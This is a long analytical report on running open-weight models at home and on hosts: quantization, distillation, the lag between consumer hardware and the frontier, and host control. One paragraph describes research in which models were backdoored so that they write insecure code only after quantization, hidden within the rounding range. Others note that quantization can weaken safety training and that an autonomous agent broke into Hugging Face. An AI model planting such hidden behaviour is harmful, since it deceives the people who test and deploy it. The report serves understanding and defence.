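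The table lists the speeds people have measured for a single conversation. Contexts and software differ, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Hardware | Bits per parameter | Tokens per second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MacBook Pro M5 Max, 128 GB | 2 | 39 | *DwarfStar* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DGX Spark, 128 GB | 2 | 17 | Morishige |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Mac Studio M3 Ultra, 512 GB | 4 | 36 | *DwarfStar* |
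| Kimi K3 | Four Mac Studios, 2 TB in total | not given | 15 | MindStudio |
| Kimi K3 | PC with 768 GB and two RTX 5090s | 2 | 4 | 0dev |
| Kimi K3 | Workstation with 512 GB and two RTX 6000s | not given | 0.23 | 0dev |
| Kimi K3 | B200 chips, if the file fits | not given | about 20 | Unsloth |

A small machine can also serve several conversations at once, though each one slows down. Morishige ran a modified version of *DwarfStar* on a DGX Spark and got 22 tokens per second from a single request. Eight simultaneous requests produced 58 tokens per second in total, or about seven each, and the total did not rise further with twelve.

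Another method is to have a small model draft the next few tokens and the large one check them together. If the guesses are good, the large model produces several tokens in one pass. In Morishige's tests, one combination of draft model and software made DeepSeek-V4-Flash 22% slower, and another made it 2% faster, a difference within his margin of error.

### Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one

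Quantization and offloading keep all of a model's parameters. Distillation produces a new model with fewer of them. In the version that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed in 2015, the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. At each position in a text, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −Σ teacher's probability of a token × ln(student's probability of that token)

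Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is", the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 6% and Melbourne 4%, while the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The loss is 0.77. It would fall to 0.39, the lowest possible value, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

The other version trains the student on text that the teacher has written. If the teacher writes "Canberra", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the student learns only that Canberra came next, not that the teacher gave Sydney a higher probability than Melbourne. Over many samples the teacher's choices would reveal its probabilities, so both versions have the same goal, but learning from text takes more examples. This version is still useful because it doesn't need access to the teacher's parameters, and hosts usually return only text or the probabilities of a few leading tokens.

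DeepSeek used the second version for its R1 model in January 2025. Its researchers trained six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on about 800,000 examples that they had prepared with R1. They reported these scores, in per cent, for the teacher and three of the students:

| Model | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | GPQA Diamond (science questions) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
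| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The largest of these students scored about 87 to 91% as high as its teacher with a twentieth of the parameters, and it fits on a 32 GB gaming card when stored at 4 bits per parameter. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher's examples, by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and it scored only 47% on the maths test. These results come from the developer, but they are strong evidence that a teacher's worked solutions help a small model on this type of problem.

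Other abilities transfer less well. Li's tests of obscure knowledge suggest that a student has less room for facts than its teacher. A student also learns mainly what the examples cover. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style much better than its factual accuracy. The models impressed human raters at first, and only more targeted tests revealed the weakness.

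Training on maths and code also gives a student few examples of refusing to help with a crime. R1 had a later stage of training meant to make it more helpful and less harmful, but DeepSeek trained the published students on examples alone. Anyone who deploys a student therefore needs to test its safety separately.

Download records give only a partial view of distillation. Longpre and colleagues found that models labelled as distilled did not become more popular. But instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback became much more common, and both often use a larger model to write or judge examples.

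### Who converts the models

Developers leave much of the conversion work to others. For example, Qwen's 54 official files make up 0.2% of the conversions of its models to GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023 so that people could run a language model on a MacBook. His company joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the main website for open models now also supports one of the main programs for running them at home.

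The number of GGUF pages rose by 464% in seven months of 2026, while pages for Transformers, Hugging Face's own software library, rose by 16%, according to The AI Wire. These are counts of pages, not users, and a single new model can lead to dozens of conversions.

The share of downloads is better evidence of how many people rely on intermediaries. Three intermediaries together had over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. The largest, lmstudio-community, prepares files for the desktop program LM Studio. Longpre and colleagues put its share of downloads of recent models at 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. The other two are comfy, which repackages image and video generators, and mlx-community, which converts models for Apple chips.

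A developer's apparent popularity depends on who gets credit for a converted file. In some of their charts, Longpre and colleagues credit the original model's developer, so downloads of lmstudio-community's conversions count toward companies such as Qwen. Unsloth would also lose downloads under this method. Hugging Face's mid-2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth as the third-largest source of derivatives.

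Intermediaries also affect how soon people can run a model. In May 2026, Morishige could run the preview of DeepSeek-V4-Flash on his DGX Spark only with Sanfilippo's program. llama.cpp gained support for the model on 29 June, after volunteers added about 4,700 lines of code. When DeepSeek released the finished version on 31 July, Unsloth published GGUF files the same day, because the architecture hadn't changed. Tencent took eleven days to make its own GGUF files for Hy3, a model with 299 billion parameters. A new architecture can thus add weeks to the adoption lag for people who run models at home, while an update to an already supported one adds almost nothing.

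People who rely on a small project also depend on its maintainers' plans. Sanfilippo's program reads only files made for a few models, and he may drop a model when a better one appears. But he supports hardware that larger projects neglect. He reports 120 tokens per second in total from a server with eight older Nvidia L40S cards, which he says vLLM no longer supports for new models.

### Who checks the converted models

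Anyone can upload a converted model, and nobody has to test it first. Intermediaries do most of the checking. Unsloth measures agreement and perplexity for some of its files. Sanfilippo tests new GLM-5.2 formats against a fixed set of 100 cases before he supports them. 42ailab's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash* describes a byte-for-byte copy of Sanfilippo's files for users in China, who can confirm that nobody has altered it. That check proves where a file came from but not that the model works well.

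*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, an analysis of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that as people adapt one model into another, the descriptions that should help users choose tend to become shorter and more automated. Licences also tend to become more permissive, often in violation of the original's terms. A company that downloads a conversion of an adapted model may therefore not know how its maker tested it or whether using it is legal.

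Average quality figures are also a poor measure of safety. If one in a thousand tokens in the test text belongs to a refusal, a compressed model could get all of those tokens wrong and its overall agreement with the original would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. *Q-resafe* (Chen et al., 2025) tested common quantization methods for their effect on safety and found that they can weaken a model's safety training. Further tuning restored much of it, but a user has to know about the loss before repairing it.

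A malicious developer could exploit the rounding. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira and colleagues (2025) trained models that behaved normally at full precision but wrote insecure code after conversion to GGUF. They hid the bad behaviour in the original by adjusting its parameters only within the range that rounds to the same whole numbers, so the compressed version still had it. A safety test of the original would miss this, so an honest person could convert the model and unknowingly produce the harmful version.

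Heavily compressed models can still be useful for serious work. After an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, but the models refused. The staff completed the analysis on their own machines with a quantized version of GLM-5.2, according to The AI Wire. The case shows why a security team might want a model it controls, and why it matters how a compressed model handles dangerous requests.

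A basic check would take little computation. A developer could publish 1,000 test prompts with the original model's answers, and intermediaries could run the prompts on every converted file. If each reply were 500 tokens long, Kimi K3 would need 35 hours to answer all the prompts on the home PC that produces four tokens per second. On B200 chips, where Unsloth reports a total of more than 120 tokens per second, it would need about 70 minutes. Hidden reasoning would add to both times, but each file has to be checked only once, however many people download it.

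## How soon does a frontier capability reach ordinary hardware?

On standard tests, models that fit on one gaming graphics card have taken roughly 6 to 12 months to match the world's best models. That range dates from 2025, and a rough comparison for 2026 falls within it. The delay is probably longer for real work, especially for tasks that take hours or depend on obscure knowledge. It would also be much longer if the cards' owners had to train their own models.

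### Models that fit on one gaming card

The research organisation Epoch AI measured this lag in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). It first worked out the largest model that Nvidia's best gaming card could hold at 4 bits per parameter. With 6.6 GiB set aside for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB for other software needs, the limit was 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090.

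Epoch AI then compared the best open-weight models below these limits with the frontier, meaning the most capable models of any kind at a given time. For each of four measures, it fitted one straight line through the top scores of small models and another through the top frontier scores. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 months |
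| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of benchmarks | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Which of two answers users prefer | 12.4 months |

The index includes both GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so three of the four results partly overlap. On LM Arena, small models gained 125 points a year and the frontier gained 80, so the average of 12.4 months probably overstates the lag at the end of the period.

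A model can be close to the frontier on one test and far behind it on another. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, released in March 2025, scored 1,363 points on LM Arena, a score Claude 3.5 Sonnet had first passed less than five months earlier. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma 3 scored 43%, which Claude 3 Opus had passed more than a year earlier.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The short context may also make the lag look shorter than it is. Reasoning models already averaged up to 20,000 tokens per answer, and at that length the context would take up about 15 GiB of memory. By the same formula, the RTX 5090 would have room for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for several of the best small models in the study.

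Other choices make the lag look longer than it has to be. Epoch AI counts only models that fit entirely in the card's memory, which puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage. It expects that offloading part of a larger model to main memory would shorten the lag modestly.

### A rough comparison for 2026

*Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, included no newer edition of the gaming-card study in late November 2026. But the data for its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models include one suitable model. The data use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score.

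Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 when it came out in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 was the first model in the data to clearly exceed that score, with 147.3 in April 2025, so the lag was about ten months.

The lag estimated from Qwen's score is very uncertain, because the score's 90% interval runs from 141.0 to 151.4. Frontier models passed the lower value about 14 months before Qwen's release and the upper value about three months before. The hosted version may also differ from the one people download, and someone running the model on a graphics card would have to compress it to 4 bits. The comparison is therefore consistent with the 2025 range, but it can't show whether the lag has grown or shrunk since then.

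Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that the best score among models that run on a laptop doubled every 10.7 months up to May 2026, rising from about 10 to 47 in two years. If it had doubled every two years, in line with Moore's law, it would have reached only about 20. The hardware hardly changed, and Hugging Face attributes most of the gain to mixture-of-experts models and stronger quantization. However, a doubled score doesn't mean that a model is twice as capable. The top model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, also needs far more memory than an ordinary laptop has.

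### Open-weight models of any size

The lag is shorter for deployers with a large server. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. In an earlier study that covered January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

To calculate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the frontier was not significantly better. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose to six months.

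The difference in scores also suggests that six months is closer to the truth. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, and Epoch AI calculates in a separate analysis that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024:

8 points ÷ 14 points per year = 0.57 years, or about seven months

Even that estimate may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't tune their models for. Leading closed developers also hold back some of their most capable models, so the public frontier may be behind their best internal models.

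An open model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable, if the frontier has just advanced suddenly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a score that a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 reached it, the best closed model scored 60.

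### Cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

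The higher figure comes from simulated networks in which a model has to plan and complete a whole attack. The main one requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, but here it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before it. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

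AISI cautions that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps AISI has seen. In joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. It couldn't complete the hardest stages of turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks.

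By October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months, based on GLM-5.3. Its cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known type of weakness, as Epoch AI explains in its analysis of Mythos. AISI's narrow tasks cover more skills, so the difference between four months and six or seven doesn't necessarily mean the lag has grown.

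| Source | Model that catches up | Compared with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Best model that fits a gaming card | Frontier, four measures | 6–12 months |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's data, February 2026 | Qwen 3.5 Flash, 35 billion parameters | Frontier, many benchmarks | about 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight model of any size | Best closed model, many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
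| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Closed models on narrow cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Closed models on long simulated attacks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models, mostly on writing exploits | 6–7 months |

Only the first two rows cover hardware an individual might own. The models in the other rows may need a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

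### A simple model of the wait

These lags are surprisingly short compared with what efficiency gains alone would produce. Suppose the first developer to reach a capability needed resources *C*, and the requirement then falls by a factor of *g* every year. A user with only *C* ÷ *R* has to wait until the requirement has fallen that far:

*C* ÷ *g*^wait = *C* ÷ *R*

wait in years = ln *R* ÷ ln *g*

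| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | User has 1/5 of the resources | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 0.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 0.7 years | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |

The wait grows slowly with *R*, because having a tenth of the resources adds only a fixed amount of time. At a tenfold gain per year, that is one more year.

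Efficiency would have to improve about 1,750-fold a year, far more than any published estimate, for a user with a hundredth of the frontier's resources to wait only 7.4 months for a frontier capability. Either the relevant difference in resources is much smaller than a hundredfold, or small deployers benefit from something the formula leaves out, and probably both.

### Efficiency in training and in use

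Training and inference become cheaper at different rates. A company that wants to train its own model needs cheaper training, while someone who downloads a finished model only needs it to run on less powerful hardware.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. They also report that better algorithms halved, every nine months, the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy, a 2.5-fold reduction a year. Together, these trends make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. The actual cost of training one image classifier fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or at least 3.8-fold a year.

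Those figures are old and mostly concern image recognition. Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate for language models. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and has an ECI score of 126. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and scores 133. Training compute therefore fell 6.4-fold in 21 months, or 2.8-fold a year. The true gain must be larger, because DeepSeek-V3 was also the better model.

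Other pairs of models give very different rates. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months after Claude's release, with about an eighth of the training computation. The two developers almost certainly differed in efficiency to begin with, so three months of progress can't explain the whole difference. DeepSeek may also have trained R1 on the outputs of other models, whose own training computation isn't counted in R1's total.

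The best recent estimates for inference are based on prices. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the five- to tenfold yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance to competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. To isolate the gain from algorithms, they looked only at open models, which removed the effect of competition, and then divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold a year. Epoch AI found that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, with large differences between tasks.

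A host's customers benefit from all three causes, so with a hundredth of the frontier's budget they would wait between 2.0 and 2.9 years at these rates. People who keep the same gaming card don't benefit from cheaper chips or price wars between hosts, so they would wait 4.2 years at a threefold gain each year.

### Why gaming cards catch up sooner

People who run a model on their own graphics card don't have to pay to train it. A large developer such as Alibaba can use thousands of chips to train a model that fits on one card. For card owners, the relevant gap is therefore between their card and the machine needed to run a frontier model, not the cluster used to train one.

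That difference was fairly small in 2025 if Erdil's estimates are right. He put GPT-4o at around 200 billion parameters, five times as many as an RTX 5090 can hold by Epoch AI's calculation. With *R* = 5 and a yearly gain of six- to tenfold, the wait is 8 to 11 months, close to the measured lags. The match may be partly luck, because nobody has measured how quickly the memory needed for a fixed capability falls, and the decline in price is a poor substitute for that measurement.

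The first models to reach a new level of capability are often bigger than they need to be. OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, and they scored 147.3 and 146.9 on ECI, so o3's size wasn't necessary for that score. GPT-4 is a more extreme case. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 narrowly beat GPT-4's June 2023 version on LM Arena a year later with about one sixty-seventh as many parameters, though GPT-4's parameter count is unconfirmed. Part of that reduction came from the one-time move to the Chinchilla scaling law.

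Small models can also make up for their size by reasoning longer. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 57.5% on GPQA-Diamond in December 2024. Less than five months later, a version of the same size that reasons before it answers scored 68.9%. Each answer takes longer and the context needs more memory, but the parameters take up the same amount of memory. Distillation also helps small models. Tuning to benchmarks may make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

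The formula predicts a much longer wait for the frontier of 2026. Li estimated that Claude Fable 5 has about 3.5 trillion parameters, 88 times the gaming card's limit. At a yearly gain of three- to tenfold, card owners would catch up in two to four years. If a model that fits on one RTX 5090 matches Fable 5 by mid-2027, Li's estimate is too high, Fable 5 is larger than its performance requires, or the memory needed for a given capability falls faster than prices do.

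### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz and colleagues argue that greater efficiency has two effects at once. The access effect lets more organisations train a model with a given level of performance. The performance effect lets everyone train a better model with the same money, including those who spend most. They express the relationship like this:

performance = algorithmic efficiency (hardware price performance (investment))

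Hardware price performance is how much computation a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency is how much performance that computation yields. Both improve over time, so a fixed budget buys more performance each year. If a large company, a medium-sized firm and an individual each have a fixed annual budget, the large company, which spends the most, reaches a new capability first. The firm reaches it a few years later and the individual later still, by which time the large company has something better.

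If performance rises with the logarithm of investment, a threefold gain in efficiency adds the same amount to every developer's performance, so the performance gap between two developers stays the same. If the larger developer invests *R* times as much and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the smaller developer is always ln *R* ÷ ln *g* years behind. Both the gap and the lag grow if the larger developer also raises its spending each year while the smaller one doesn't.

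This conclusion depends on leaders still having room to improve. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company with a thousand times the budget of its rivals has gained almost no advantage at that task. Once leaders reach such a ceiling, others can catch up. But in contests such as share trading, even a tiny lead can be worth a great deal.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that developers can use only models they have trained themselves. They then drop all three assumptions. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, which should widen the gap. But hosted access and published parameters let smaller users avoid the cost of training.

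### The argument against the 2025 and 2026 record

Both effects appear in the ECI data. In February 2026, Qwen 3.5 Flash brought roughly the frontier performance of spring 2025 to models small enough for a gaming card. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 that same month, almost 12 points higher, which is a ten-month lead at the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year. People with one gaming card could run much better models than a year earlier, but they were still about as far behind the frontier.

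Large closed developers also kept reaching new levels first. OpenAI and Google held the ECI records from o1-mini in September 2024 through Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests have also always been closed. This fits the argument, but it doesn't show that efficiency kept these developers ahead, because they were also spending more every year and might have led even without better algorithms.

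Access spread much faster than the training figures suggest. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026 after an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 less than six months earlier with about eleven times as much computation, although Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. If the computation needed for a given score falls 3.6-fold each year, a developer using an eleventh as much should need almost two years to catch up. Kimi K2.5's slightly lower score is not nearly enough to explain why it took less than six months.

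The data show little sign of the expected widening of the gap. Epoch AI's average lag for open models rose from three months to four, while AISI's cyber figures fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. If the price of fixed performance falls tenfold a year, even a threefold rise should add about half a year to the lag every year for a user with a fixed budget. Neither the gaming-card data nor the open-model data show such an increase so far.

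The main reason is probably that most people get new capabilities from models that others have trained and published, a point Pilz and colleagues add late in their argument. Their basic model therefore describes competition between developers better than it describes how long someone with a gaming card has to wait. If the few companies that publish strong small models stopped doing so, card owners would have to wait for another developer willing to publish them, however quickly training became cheaper.

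### What could lengthen the lag

Some capabilities need a lot of computation per answer. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the average length of reasoning models' answers was growing fivefold a year. At that rate, a model generating text at the same speed on the same graphics card would take five times as long to answer after one year.

Long agent tasks make this problem worse. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack. Most of these are probably text the model rereads at every step, but if a tenth were new output, one attempt would take three days on a laptop that produces 39 tokens per second and 29 days on a home PC that runs Kimi K3 at four tokens per second. A capability can be cheap to rent long before it is practical to run at home. AISI calculated that 100 million tokens would cost $1.19 through DeepSeek's own service.

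Standard tests may also mismeasure the lag on such tasks. Interconnects points out that both CAISI and Epoch AI test coding with a simple program that lets the model run commands. Developers train their models to work inside much more elaborate tools, such as Claude Code. We can't tell from these tests whether better tools would widen or narrow the gap.

The shortage of memory chips has already made it harder for ordinary hardware to catch up. An RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500 when Epoch AI published its study in August 2025 and about $9,400 in October 2026. If algorithms improve threefold a year, that increase cancels about 14 months of progress, which is all the progress made between those dates. Someone who bought the card in 2025 has still benefited from every new model since then, but the same budget in 2026 covers only about a quarter of the price.

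Benchmarks can miss whether a model is good enough for paid work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue growth. If so, the lag in useful work was much longer than R1's test scores suggested. But the claim about R1 is too strong, because DeepSeek's models accounted for most of the tokens that OpenRouter reported for leading open models in mid-2025, and at least some of those customers were presumably paying for useful results.

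On a given card, the wait for frontier-level factual knowledge may never end. Li found no significant improvement over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size can recall. *g* is therefore close to 1 in the formula, which puts ln *g* close to zero and makes the wait extremely long for any model smaller than the frontier model. Unless the model can use a search engine, the owner would need a card with more memory.

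## Who controls access to models that only large operators can run?

When people pay a host to run a model that is too large for their own machines, the host sets the price, decides who may use the model and for what, and can withdraw it. The effect on customers depends largely on whether they can get the same model elsewhere. In 2026 developers kept some capabilities in-house or offered them only to organisations they had chosen, so most customers couldn't buy them.

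### One host or many

The developer of a closed model is normally its only host. Cloud companies such as Microsoft resell some closed models, but *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) counts these resellers as part of the developer's own service because they don't compete with it.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable public model when it came out in September 2026, shows how much a single host controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), automated monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised. ChatGPT users may be able to review the action and continue, but a task sent through OpenAI's developer interface ends. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get more refusals. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

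The host can also change the terms from one version to the next. GPT-6 Astra cost developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens at launch, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that its successor costs $8 and $40. But OpenAI also tightened the limits on cybersecurity help, and Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) says the company admits that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. Most customers got a better model for less money, but the security researchers who got a worse one can't buy GPT-6.2 Astra from a rival on other terms.

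Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model. Nagle and Yue describe companies, such as Together AI and Groq, that run other developers' models and compete on price and speed. These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, so competition pushes their prices towards the cost of the computation. They can read and monitor their customers' requests just as OpenAI can, but a customer who dislikes one host's terms can move to another and keep the same model.

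The largest open-weight models may offer less choice of host. A host can run Kimi K2 on a rented eight-chip server, but fewer hosts can meet Kimi K3's licence condition and its recommended minimum of 64 chips.

### Renting a server or paying by the token

A deployer who rents a server pays the same whether it is busy or idle, while a host's customer pays for each token. The two cost the same at this volume:

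break-even tokens per hour = server rent per hour ÷ price per token

Eight H200 chips, enough to run the 4-bit version of Kimi K2 Thinking, rent for about $37 an hour, or $27,000 a month. The table compares that rent with three token prices. The first is the average price OpenRouter users paid for open models between May and September 2025, which Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* The other two are the November 2026 prices of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, assuming three input tokens for every output token.

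| Alternative to renting | Price per million tokens | Break-even per second | Break-even per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average open model through a host | $0.23 | 44,500 tokens | 117 billion tokens |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $4 | 2,600 tokens | 6.7 billion tokens |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $16 | 640 tokens | 1.7 billion tokens |

The server would have difficulty reaching the first figure. An H200 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Kimi K2 needs about 64 billion per token, so eight chips could process no more than about 124,000 tokens per second. To break even, the deployer would have to keep them above a third of that limit day and night. That may be possible when the chips mostly process long prompts, but generating text is much slower.

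The average of 23 cents is also over a year old and includes models much smaller than Kimi K2. If a host charged a dollar per million tokens, the break-even point would fall to about 10,000 tokens per second, which is still a lot for one organisation.

Suppose a university has 10,000 students who each use 10,000 tokens a day, or 3 billion tokens a month. Those tokens would cost about $700 a month through a host at the 2025 average price, $12,000 with GPT-6.2 Sol and $27,000 on a rented server. Renting the server for only four hours a day would cost about $4,500, but students would have to wait for those hours. The server becomes cheaper than GPT-6.2 Astra at just over half the university's volume, but it is only a useful alternative if the open model does the work well enough.

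An organisation may still want its own server to handle confidential data, to keep a model that nobody else can change or withdraw, or to do work that closed models refuse. Closed models refused such work for Hugging Face's security staff, for example.

### Which models people pay for

Closed models handled about 80% of the tokens and brought in nearly 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, despite their higher prices. Nagle and Yue put the average price of closed models at six times that of open models. Eastwood gives averages of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open models, a ratio of about eight.

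Nagle and Yue found that many customers chose a closed model when an open one was cheaper and scored higher on benchmarks. They calculated that OpenRouter's customers would have saved $104–146 million in 2025, or 57–80% of what they spent, by switching in such cases. They then applied a savings rate of about 70% to an estimated $35.1 billion market to get their headline figure of $24.8 billion in possible savings a year.

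That figure probably overstates what customers would gain. It assumes that the whole market resembles a service with just under 1% of it, and it leaves out the cost of switching. Nagle told Eastwood that companies build many of their own tools around a closed model, so moving to another can be expensive at first. Some also have security or regulatory concerns about Chinese developers. Others, he said, mistakenly think that using an open model makes their data public. Nagle and Yue say they can't separate these reasons. Their method also relies on benchmark scores, and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, so some open models that scored better may not have been better for the customer's work.

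By mid-2026 the token shares on OpenRouter had reversed. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the venture investor Tunguz, reports that open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens and closed models 30.9%. If closed models still cost six to eight times as much, they would bring in 73–78% of the revenue. MindStudio's *Open Weights vs Closed Weights* reports a similar pattern on the hosting platform Vercel, where open-weight models overtook closed ones in tokens between June and August but closed developers kept most of the revenue. This is weak support, because MindStudio is a vendor reporting another company's data.

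OpenRouter's figures probably overstate the use of open models. Nagle says it attracts people who want to switch between models, and customers who only want OpenAI's models can go directly to OpenAI. The figures also leave out chatbot subscriptions such as ChatGPT, where closed models are very popular. They omit open models that people run on their own machines as well, which biases the figures the other way. Tunguz himself cautions that OpenRouter "is not the whole AI economy". The reversal is good evidence that developers who can easily switch have moved towards open models, but it doesn't show that most AI use has.

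Customers can also abandon an open model quickly. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's share of the leading open models' tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. Chinese developers' share rose from 2.8% to 72.7% over 14 months. These figures cover only each month's top ten models, so Meta's models may still have had some users. Competition between hosts doesn't remove the dependence on developers, because hosts can only offer what developers publish. A developer can't take back released parameters, but it can keep its next model closed.

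### Capabilities that most customers can't buy

A new closed model usually goes through several stages before the general public can pay to use it. At first, only the developer's staff use it. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had been training a new internal model since 28 August and that the model's benchmark results were unprecedented. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to the public six days after that training started, so it was already working on a more capable model before most customers had tried Astra.

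Developers may restrict access even among their own staff. According to Infobae, OpenAI assessed how GPT-6.2 Astra behaved before allowing wider internal use in Codex, its programming tool. It also isolated its research systems more strictly and built a central system called Control Room that can stop the model's tasks.

Selected customers often get access next. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users and developers within days, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) explains that businesses got the model first so they could fix weaknesses in their systems, and compares this with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

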